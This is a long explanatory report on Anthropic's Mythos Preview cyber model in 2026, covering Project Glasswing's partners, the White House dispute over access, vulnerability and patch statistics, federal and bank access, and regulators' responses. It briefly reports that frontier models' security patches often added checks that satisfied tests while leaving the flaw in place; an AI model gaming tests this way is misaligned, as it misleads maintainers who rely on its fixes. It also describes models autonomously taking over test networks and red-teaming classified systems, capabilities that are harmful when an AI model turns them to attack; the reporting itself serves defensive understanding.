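The tests also gave companies a reason to want a lot of access. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt. The writer Drew Breunig, whose argument Willison (2026) summarised, concluded that defenders would have to use more tokens looking for flaws in a system than attackers use exploiting them. If he is right, companies that lack the model or cannot afford to use it much are at a disadvantage.

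### Who got a place, and on what terms

Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners: three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google), four hardware makers (NVIDIA, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure", the only criterion stated in the announcement. Several partners had already been using the model for weeks.

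Some of the partners were also Anthropic's suppliers or resellers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resold access to the model through their cloud services, and The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* mentions new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom to expand Anthropic's computing capacity. These companies would probably have qualified anyway, since a large part of the world's software runs on their products, but no outside body checked Anthropic's choices. Anthropic suggested in the announcement that an independent organisation might eventually run such work.

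The model was nearly free for the first participants because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of about $2 million for each of the first 50 organisations. Once the credits were used up, the price was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million tokens written. At those rates, one attempt at the British range using the full 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers.

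In return, participants were to use Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source code, including simulated attacks on those systems. They were also to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

The announcement included instructions for open-source maintainers to apply for access, but none for other companies. The federal technology chiefs without Mythos were therefore in much the same position as a company that Anthropic had not approached, except that they also needed the White House's permission. By June, Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, thousands of times more than it had given access in April.

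### Unauthorised access

A small group in a private online forum gained access to the model without an invitation on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Later in April, after Bloomberg reported the incident, Anthropic said it was investigating.

The details remained unclear, and the news reports do not describe any harm by the group. But the incident weakened the case for a restricted release, which protects the public only if the chosen organisations and their suppliers can keep everyone else out. Each new member adds people and systems through which an outsider could gain access. When the programme expanded in June, every new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

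### The dispute over 70 more organisations

In late April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. An unnamed official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House objected. The figure of 70 is at best a rough guide to demand, because it counts only organisations Anthropic was prepared to admit.

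Officials objected because they feared that wider access would lead to misuse, of which the unauthorised access was a recent example. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use, and the NSA was already using Mythos. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, officials including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors and would have to wait for more.

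Anthropic denied the second point. A spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in". The Next Web noted that Anthropic was considering a huge fundraising round, partly to pay for the infrastructure to run Mythos at scale. This is consistent with the denial, since a company can have enough capacity for 120 customers and still need more for thousands. About a month after the objection, Anthropic admitted roughly twice as many new organisations as it had first proposed, which somewhat supports the denial, although it may have obtained more capacity in the meantime.

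Anthropic could have gone ahead with the expansion, although some headlines described the White House as having blocked it. None of the accounts mentions a law that required the company to get permission, and officials only told it that they disagreed. Even Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed after the dispute, left the choice of recipients to developers.

Anthropic had strong reasons not to defy the White House. It was still challenging the Pentagon's designation and Trump's order against its products in court. Dario Amodei had met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that month, and both sides called the meeting productive. White House staff were also drafting an executive action that might let agencies use Anthropic's models despite the designation. Defying the White House for the sake of 70 customers could have ruined Anthropic's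 chance of a settlement. Hegseth had also threatened in February to invoke the Defense Production Act, which showed that the government was willing to look for legal powers once persuasion had failed.

The White House also depended on Anthropic because agencies wanted Mythos, which limited how hard officials could push the company. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" turns one agency's negotiating position into the administration's policy, and that other agencies then seek exceptions. She was talking about the Pentagon's designation, but the dispute over Mythos had a similar basis. Officials could influence who received the model because Anthropic wanted to win back the government as a customer.

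On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. It had spent "several weeks" working with the government and others on the expansion. The new members included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, as well as companies whose software many other organisations use. Anthropic's criterion, which it explained more precisely than it had in April, was that a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

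The objection therefore probably delayed the expansion by about a month and may have influenced who was included, but it did not keep the programme small. Anthropic may have needed most of that month anyway to check its new members' security. The company did not say whether officials had approved the list or whether the 70 organisations from April were on it.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported the first results six weeks after the launch. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 serious ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier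 with Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures come from the partners through Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check most of them. A company such as Microsoft can find and repair a flaw in its own product without telling anyone. Mozilla's count is the most persuasive because it refers to completed repairs in a product anyone can inspect.

Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are easier to follow. The company maintains a public dashboard of the results and a ledger with an entry for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the dashboard's figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November:

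| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched flaws as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The figures include flaws found by other Claude models as well as Mythos, but they show that finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. In May Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time.

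The harshest assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) explains that Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from the ledger's 7,349 entries, which left 5,276. Anthropic had marked only 217 of these as fixed. It had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report the remaining 193. Only 15 of the fixes dated from after early September, though Anthropic had added almost 12,000 possible flaws to its total in that time.

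*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German comparison of the two sets of numbers, traced the gap between 217 and 629 to a difference in definition. Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The figure of 217 includes only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. The higher figure better measures how much software is safer, though by either count nearly nine tenths or more of the reported flaws had no known fix. Cornelißen also pointed out that VulnCheck ended its review with an advertisement for its own products. He is not neutral either, since he runs a small AI scanning service.

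Two of Garrity's other criticisms are weaker than they look. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same as another of Anthropic's own. The 1,654 duplicates are therefore a sign of careless counting, not, as Garrity argued, of other people finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports sat waiting. He also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs he could attribute to Anthropic, and took this as evidence against the danger. But the programme was meant to get flaws fixed before attackers could use them, so its success would also produce a low number.

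His complaint about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and confirmed 94.2% of those, according to Anthropic. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without that check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity and nine still needed a decision. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

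Anthropic agrees that human checking is the bottleneck. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced a free scanner for projects that want one, which gives maintainers more findings but leaves more of the checking to them. By then the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000 of them.

AI has been less help with repairs. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports a test in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tried to patch six serious, complex flaws. Few of the patches closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers did not test Mythos, and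 six difficult flaws are a small sample, but the result helps explain why skilled maintainers remain necessary. Companies that repair their own code have found this easier. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 flaws with a public model, Claude Opus 4.7.

### How long the head start lasted

In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. By one measure OpenAI already had one. On 30 April Willison had pointed out that the AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was generally available. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on expert tasks, though the difference was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also completed a test called The Last Ones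 in three of ten attempts, as often as Mythos Preview had at first.

Mythos kept a larger lead in turning flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend. Glasswing members therefore had capabilities the public lacked for at least three weeks and perhaps several months, depending on which ability mattered to them.

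Mozilla and Cloudflare could make good use of even a few weeks because they had their own engineers and their own code, but open-source projects could not. By 22 May, at least three weeks after GPT-5.5 was released, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

By autumn OpenAI's models had gone well past the level Mythos Preview reached in April. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and, according to Mathrubhumi, delayed public access because it was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. The AI Security Institute had meanwhile built harder cyber ranges, and in December its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for the hardest, Zero Energy. This range has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took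 over the network in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and that an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. It also noted that the test was easier than a real attack because the institute had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The institute has not yet published Zero Energy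 results for other companies' models, so the test does not show whether OpenAI is ahead of the current version of Mythos.

A public release has not given everyone these abilities, because the public versions run with safeguards that the institute switched off. Security teams now need permission to use a model that blocks fewer of their requests. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, where security teams can apply for three levels of access, and moved Glasswing's members into one of those levels. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* described this as a merger of the two programmes. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, Trusted Access for Cyber, which Mierczuk and colleagues used for their patching tests. In April a company outside Glasswing mostly had to wait for Anthropic to choose it, but by October its security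 team could apply, though Anthropic still decided who qualified.

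## Federal agencies seeking access to Mythos

In February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A court suspended his order on 26 March, and 12 days later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Civilian agencies could legally deal with the company again, but they did not know whether the White House would let them, and several asked.

### The email about a "modified version"

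Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at OMB, replied on 14 April with an email titled "Mythos Model Access" to technology and security chiefs at the Pentagon, the Treasury, the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State, and several other agencies. He wrote that OMB was working with AI companies and the intelligence agencies on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". According to the Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, a reprint of Bloomberg's story, he gave no timetable or firm promise of access and told the agencies only to expect more information "in the coming weeks".

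Bloomberg's story described the government as preparing to make a version of Mythos available. On 17 April an OMB spokesperson corrected that impression in Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*, adding that there were no policy changes and no policy process under way at OMB. These statements are hard to reconcile with an email about setting up safeguards, unless the work was still too informal to count as policy.

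Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that OMB sent the email because agencies had been asking whether they could use the model. The email is therefore better evidence that agencies want access than that there is any plan to grant it.

### The White House meeting and the draft workaround

Dario Amodei met with Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent on the day of OMB's correction. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). People familiar with the talks told Axios that the next steps would concern departments other than the Pentagon. An administration official said there was no progress with the Pentagon.

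By late April the White House was drafting a way around the supply-chain risk designation. Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* cited two sources who described a draft executive action, which one of them called a way to "save face and bring em back in". The White House was also inviting companies to "table reads" of possible guidance that could reverse OMB's instruction to agencies not to use Anthropic. Government Executive's *White House is drafting plans to permit federal Anthropic use* gave a similar account from an industry source and a second person. All the sources were anonymous, and some may have spoken to both outlets.

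Officials said much less on the record. The White House confirmed only that it was working with AI companies, and dismissed anything not announced by the president as "pure speculation". Trump told CNBC that Anthropic was "shaping up". Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the NSA, made the clearest named criticism. He did not think it was accurate to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he was uncomfortable that the government was not using part of the nation's capability. Nakasone sits on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, so he had no obvious commercial reason to defend Anthropic.

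Neither Executive Order 14409 nor NSPM-11, both signed in early June, gave civilian technology chiefs the practical instructions they wanted, and many were still complaining on 10 June.

### Who had the model

Access depended heavily on which part of the government an official worked for:

| | April 2026 | June and early July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA | Using Mythos Preview | Tested Mythos on classified systems; parts of the agency lost Mythos 5 |
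| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Commerce Department) | Reportedly testing Mythos Preview | Not known |
| CISA | No access | Full access to Mythos Preview from about 10 June; auditing government code by 6 July |
| Treasury | Negotiating for access | Not known |
| Many other civilian agencies | Asking whether they could use it | Still without access or clear instructions on 10 June |

Most of these entries rely on anonymous sources. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cites two people on the NSA's access, one of whom said that others in the Pentagon were using the model too. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose lawyers were arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's products endangered national security. The Pentagon was also still using Claude under its old terms, though without the latest updates.

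CISA's absence from the first group in April was odder, because its job is to defend civilian networks. Anthropic had briefed the agency on Mythos before the launch, covering both attack and defence, but did not include it. Nobody has publicly explained why. Axios suggested that turmoil at CISA may have slowed it down, but found no evidence either way. The agency was short of staff. *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, puts its losses since January 2025 at nearly a third of the workforce, and Axios puts them at more than a third. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told Congress in April that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

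Some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 in the June shutdown. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cited a person who thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. CISA had access to Mythos Preview, which the export restriction did not cover.

### Why civilian agencies wanted it, and what stopped them

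The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the power grid and the financial system, which private companies and local governments mostly run. With Mythos, they could look for weaknesses in those systems as well as their own. An administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models, because the dispute over weapons did not matter to them. The official said of the Energy Department, "You're worried about the Chinese attacking the energy grid." A second official thought Anthropic had created some of this demand through "fear tactics", using the model's hacking ability "to find friendly ears in the government".

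In early May, with no guidance from the White House, Anthropic held its own briefings on Mythos for federal technology chiefs. The chiefs needed the information, but the company providing it also wanted to sell to them.

By June the technology chiefs mostly blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House cybersecurity policy office led by Sean Cairncross. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, the fullest account, is based on five anonymous sources. One said that ONCD had largely kept technology chiefs from making their own decisions about AI models, while devoting much of its energy to talking with industry. Another said, "Nobody briefed us." Some chiefs wanted the model itself, and others wanted directions for using it. ONCD did not respond to the allegations. Several of its senior officials, including the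 head of policy, were planning to leave.

One of the five said, more favourably, that ONCD had in some cases been lobbying for wider access to frontier models, though its approach "may not be uniform". This fits an April report by Axios that Cairncross was among the officials negotiating access for civilian agencies. An office that wants a single deal for the whole government has a reason to stop agencies from making their own. If ONCD wanted such a deal, it could have been pursuing wider access while the technology chiefs saw only a ban and heard nothing further. That would not excuse the lack of communication, which ONCD could easily have fixed.

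The legal dispute with the Pentagon is a weaker explanation for the delay. Axios noted in April that Anthropic could do business with the rest of the government while the case continued. The NSA was also using Mythos, even though it is part of the department that had designated the company. The dispute probably made officials cautious, but it did not require them to make civilian agencies wait.

According to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026), officials were also considering having CISA use Mythos to scan other agencies' networks, especially for flaws that outsiders could reach from the internet, so that most agencies would not need the model themselves. Three people, including a White House official, described the idea. It would put the model in the hands of specialists and limit the number of people with access, but every agency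 would then depend on CISA, which had just lost about a third of its staff.

CISA got the model around the time these discussions became public, but without clear instructions from ONCD. By 6 July the agency was using Mythos to audit government code, according to three people cited in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), a Reuters story. One said the work was being done by CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which runs security assessments and hacking exercises across the government. Two said the team had already found many flaws. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had examined or how serious the flaws were, and CISA did not comment.

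### The test on classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and that it had taken hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The remark spread widely online after *The Economist* cited it.

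KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* carries a more limited account, which an anonymous official gave the Associated Press on 23 June. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing, and that the model had found certain flaws in highly secure systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. An official also told *The Economist*'s defence editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was "red-teaming", in which authorised testers attack a system so that its owner can repair it.

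Warner said Mythos had broken into systems, but the official confirmed only that it had found flaws in them. Finding a flaw is not the same as breaking in, because other defences may protect the flaw, or it may give an attacker access to only a small part of the system. However, the official did not say that Mythos failed to exploit the flaws, or that it could not have done so with more time. Both accounts are second-hand for the public, since Rudd has not explained what he told Warner, and the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

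Neither Warner nor the official said how many systems the testers tried, how serious the flaws were, or how much access the model had at the start, all of which affect how worrying the result is. The starting access matters especially for classified networks, which the government keeps separate from the public internet. A model that starts inside such a network skips what may be the hardest part of a real attack. The test is therefore poor evidence that an outsider with the same model could get into the NSA's systems, though it is good evidence that Mythos could help the agency find weaknesses in them.

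The NSA's red teams lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing, according to an official who spoke to *The Economist*'s editor.

### Whether access was the bottleneck

In their complaints, the technology chiefs assume that Mythos would make their agencies safer. Andersen was cautious about this, telling reporters on 10 June that "nothing's a magic wand when it comes to vulnerability remediation." After staff have checked a reported flaw, they still have to repair it without breaking a system that people depend on.

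Organisations were already struggling to repair flaws they knew about. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of these, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. The figures come from a Verizon report that two CISA officials cited in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. They are not specific to federal agencies, but they suggest that finding more flaws would not help much on its own. Some technology chiefs seem to agree. A person who had spoken to at least three of them told Washington Technology that the chiefs could not wait for access and were working with industry to install fixes faster.

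An agency's need for Mythos depends on who wrote the software it uses. Microsoft, which had Mythos from the beginning, has to repair flaws in its own products. An agency mainly has to install the updates quickly, which does not require the model. But agencies also have code that they or their contractors wrote, and no outside company is likely to search it for them. Without a capable model, an agency may not learn about a flaw in that code until an attacker uses it. CISA's audit of government code reportedly found many flaws within a month of the agency getting access. Lack of access seems to have kept those flaws from being found sooner, though nobody has reported how many of them the agencies have repaired.

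An agency blocked from Mythos could have looked for another model to search that code, such as OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5, which had been on general release since April. It would still have needed an approved service and permission to put government code into it.

### CISA's directive on urgent fixes

On 10 June, the day the complaints became public, CISA ordered civilian agencies to change how they deal with flaws. The directive, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), does not apply to national security systems or to certain systems that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies operate. Agencies must judge how urgent each flaw is by four questions:

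- Can outsiders reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers have used?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether someone has already broken in. Agencies get more time for less urgent flaws and can leave some until the next regular upgrade. CISA publishes whether each flaw in the public CVE catalogue meets the last three criteria, so an agency only has to work out which of its systems are exposed. To make this possible, CISA (2026) requires agencies to label all their publicly exposed systems and to confirm their internet addresses every quarter.

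The aim is to shift work from minor flaws to dangerous ones. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day category and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than that. He was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

CISA issued the directive in response to AI, but there is little sign that demand for Mythos caused it. The agency's stated concern is that attackers with AI may need less time to exploit a flaw after a fix comes out. Trump's June order had also called for such a directive. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck pointed out that India and Britain had issued similar guidance, which makes it more likely that CISA would have acted even without the complaints.

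The directive also does not cover most of the flaws agencies hoped to find with Mythos. Its deadlines depend on the CVE catalogue, which mainly lists flaws in software that many organisations use, so a new flaw in an agency's own code would usually have no entry. The directive speeds up the repair of known flaws, which helps with the problem Andersen described but does little to solve the technology chiefs' problem.

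Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and 180 days to start meeting the deadlines. The 180-day period ends on 7 December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether Beardsley was right.

### Access in late 2026

Judge Lin's August ruling protects Anthropic's dealings with civilian agencies. Using AI to find flaws is also no longer unusual. In November, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) described defenders using generative AI to detect flaws in source code and go through large amounts of network data. Agencies have more choice than in April, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached them in August. It is not publicly clear how many civilian agencies besides CISA have Mythos.

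CISA has not become the centre of the government's AI security work, although the June plan might have given it that role. In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the White House's latest project. The NSA, by contrast, had Mythos months before most of the government, but it is part of the Pentagon, and its continued use of the model may depend on a temporary waiver under NSPM-11.

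## Banks and other companies buying AI quickly

The largest American banks got Mythos before most civilian agencies did, and officials encouraged them to use it. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, reportedly summoned bank chief executives to an urgent meeting about the danger. Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, described the meeting in a June letter to six banks (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026). Within days of the meeting, Trump administration officials were urging banks to use the model to look for vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). The Treasury Department was still negotiating for access to the model at the time.

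Some of the banks' demand for AI therefore came from the government. The banks also hurried because they feared attackers and didn't want to fall behind other banks.

### Which banks had the model

JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic named as a launch partner. By 13 April, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing Mythos internally. Two of their chief executives soon confirmed this to investors, Sims, Azhar and Bautzer (2026) reported in *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. "We have the model," said David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley said that his bank was "permissioned" on it and that he expected competing products to follow.

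The evidence is a little weaker for the other two banks, Bank of America and Citigroup. Waters wrote that all five banks had indicated they had access, but the Reuters story she cited relied on anonymous sources for these two. She also wrote to Wells Fargo, which was not on her list of banks with the model.

Banks without access to Mythos asked whether JPMorgan had received an unfair advantage, and one source expected the question to reach the Treasury. Anthropic's terms allowed only defensive work, so any advantage would have been mainly in security. A bank that repairs its systems first may still gain if attackers move on to its rivals.

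European banks waited longer. On 20 April, several senior banking and regulatory sources told Reuters that they knew of no European institution with access. Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said that "everyone is trying to gain access", but he thought it right to limit access for now. A later Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail (2026) quoted sources who expected European banks to get the model within days or weeks. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) described talks between the EU and Anthropic as still stalled on 22 May, though its source was a cryptocurrency news site. Anthropic's June expansion to more than 15 countries may have given some European banks access.

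### What supervisors told them

The Federal Reserve warned banks about Anthropic's Mythos Preview without having access to the model itself. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported in July that the Fed had gone at least three months without it, while other institutions had started patching their systems. The Fed declined to comment. It runs payment systems that American banks depend on, so it had its own software to check as well as the banks'.

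Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, warned bank technology chiefs about Mythos by email in April, and the email became public only in July through an access-to-information request, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*. Balu (2026), in *Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, reported that OSFI had written to the country's largest institutions and that the warning also covered other advanced models.

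In a joint statement on 15 May, the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, told the industry that frontier models could already outdo a skilled human hacker, faster and at lower cost. They said boards should understand the threat, spend accordingly and consider whether they had the right insurance. Firms also needed to fix many more flaws at once, using automation where appropriate. The authorities added in a closing note that these expectations were not new.

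On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote to the heads of the 110 banks (Euronews, 2026) that the ECB directly supervises. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she required each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October, with resources, responsibilities and deadlines. The short-term priorities were faster patching, better monitoring and checks on suppliers. She also told banks to fix, without delay, the weaknesses that earlier inspections had found. On the same day the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, published a warning about frontier models. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that the EU's financial supervisors supported the warning and were working on clearer expectations for firms.

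In the July letter, Buch described a long-term change that did not depend on "any single tool", and suggested AI-based scanning only where appropriate, after a thorough assessment of its benefits and risks. This does not support ActuIA's complaint in May that the ECB was pressing banks to use a tool they could not get. American officials had been much keener than the ECB for banks to use Mythos.

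### What banks asked for in return

Banks used the threat to argue for relief from supervision. On 26 May the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for large banks, wrote to the ECB after a meeting at which the central bank had offered to consider short-term help. AFME's *Frontier AI* (2026) asked the ECB to delay inspections and simulated attacks, and to cancel a yearly questionnaire about technology risk, because these took up the time of specialists needed for repairs.

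The banks got part of this. Buch moved the questionnaire's deadline from September 2026 to February 2027 and agreed to consider changes to inspections case by case. She did not promise to delay the simulated attacks, which seems sensible, because delaying a test frees no staff time if the bank then learns of the same weakness from a real attacker.

AFME also wanted supervisors to tolerate more downtime while banks install fixes, which is reasonable if patches are going to arrive much more often. Its request for secrecy is harder to judge. It argued that firms should be able to repair a flaw before telling anyone, even a regulator, because reports of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. But it also worried that frequent public notices would erode confidence in the financial system, and withholding notices for that reason would protect banks more than their customers.

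### Smaller banks

Waters wanted banks to share more information. She asked the six chief executives what standards they had met to join Glasswing, besides being large enough to threaten the global financial system, and how other American institutions could learn about the flaws Mythos found.

Very few banks are that large. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks, supervised 961 banks in September 2025. Of these, 695 had less than $1 billion in assets and only 54 had more than $10 billion, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

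The main lobby group for small banks, the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), approached the Treasury, the White House and Glasswing's members on their behalf. It also set up a task force and advisory group of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states. Executive Order 14409 mentions community banks, and on 11 June ICBA (2026) told the Senate it hoped this would lead to "equitable access" to federal AI security resources, a broader request than access to Mythos.

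It is probably also the more useful one, because small banks usually rely on outside companies for their main software and, like an agency using Microsoft's products, mainly need to install fixes quickly. An opinion article in American Banker argued that FS-ISAC, the financial industry's organisation for sharing threat information, should quickly tell smaller banks about newly discovered flaws, and that it would need a mandate and more money to do so. The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws has a similar purpose. Anthropic also published guidance for organisations that had no access to the model (Quartz, 2026).

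### How a bank approves a supplier

A bank normally has to assess a new supplier before its staff can use the supplier's product. In June 2023, American supervisors issued joint guidance on managing outside suppliers, covering planning, background checks, the contract, monitoring and the end of the relationship. They advised banks to check most carefully where a failure would do the most harm. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes similar duties binding, including exit plans for services that support critical functions.

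AI has added questions to this process. ICBA's *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide* recommends starting with existing suppliers, because they may have added AI to products that the bank approved years ago. Buch's letter and the British statement add checks on whether suppliers can keep up with more frequent fixes.

| Step | Usual practice | Change for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Judge how important the service is, what data the supplier will see and how secure the supplier is | Ask which AI features are already active; assess AI security tools before using them |
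| Contract | Set service levels, security duties and rules for reporting incidents | Allow for emergency repairs; ask whether the supplier will give notice before activating more AI |
| Testing | Check that the product works and that any statistical model is sound | US guidance on testing models leaves out generative AI and AI agents |
| Monitoring | Review the supplier's performance and security | Check that the supplier can handle many more flaws and fixes |
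| Exit plan | Prepare to replace the supplier without interrupting the service | No specific change in Buch's letter or the British statement |

The gap in the last row is surprising because Anthropic disabled two models for every customer in June. A bank that had built one of them into an important process would have needed its exit plan that day.

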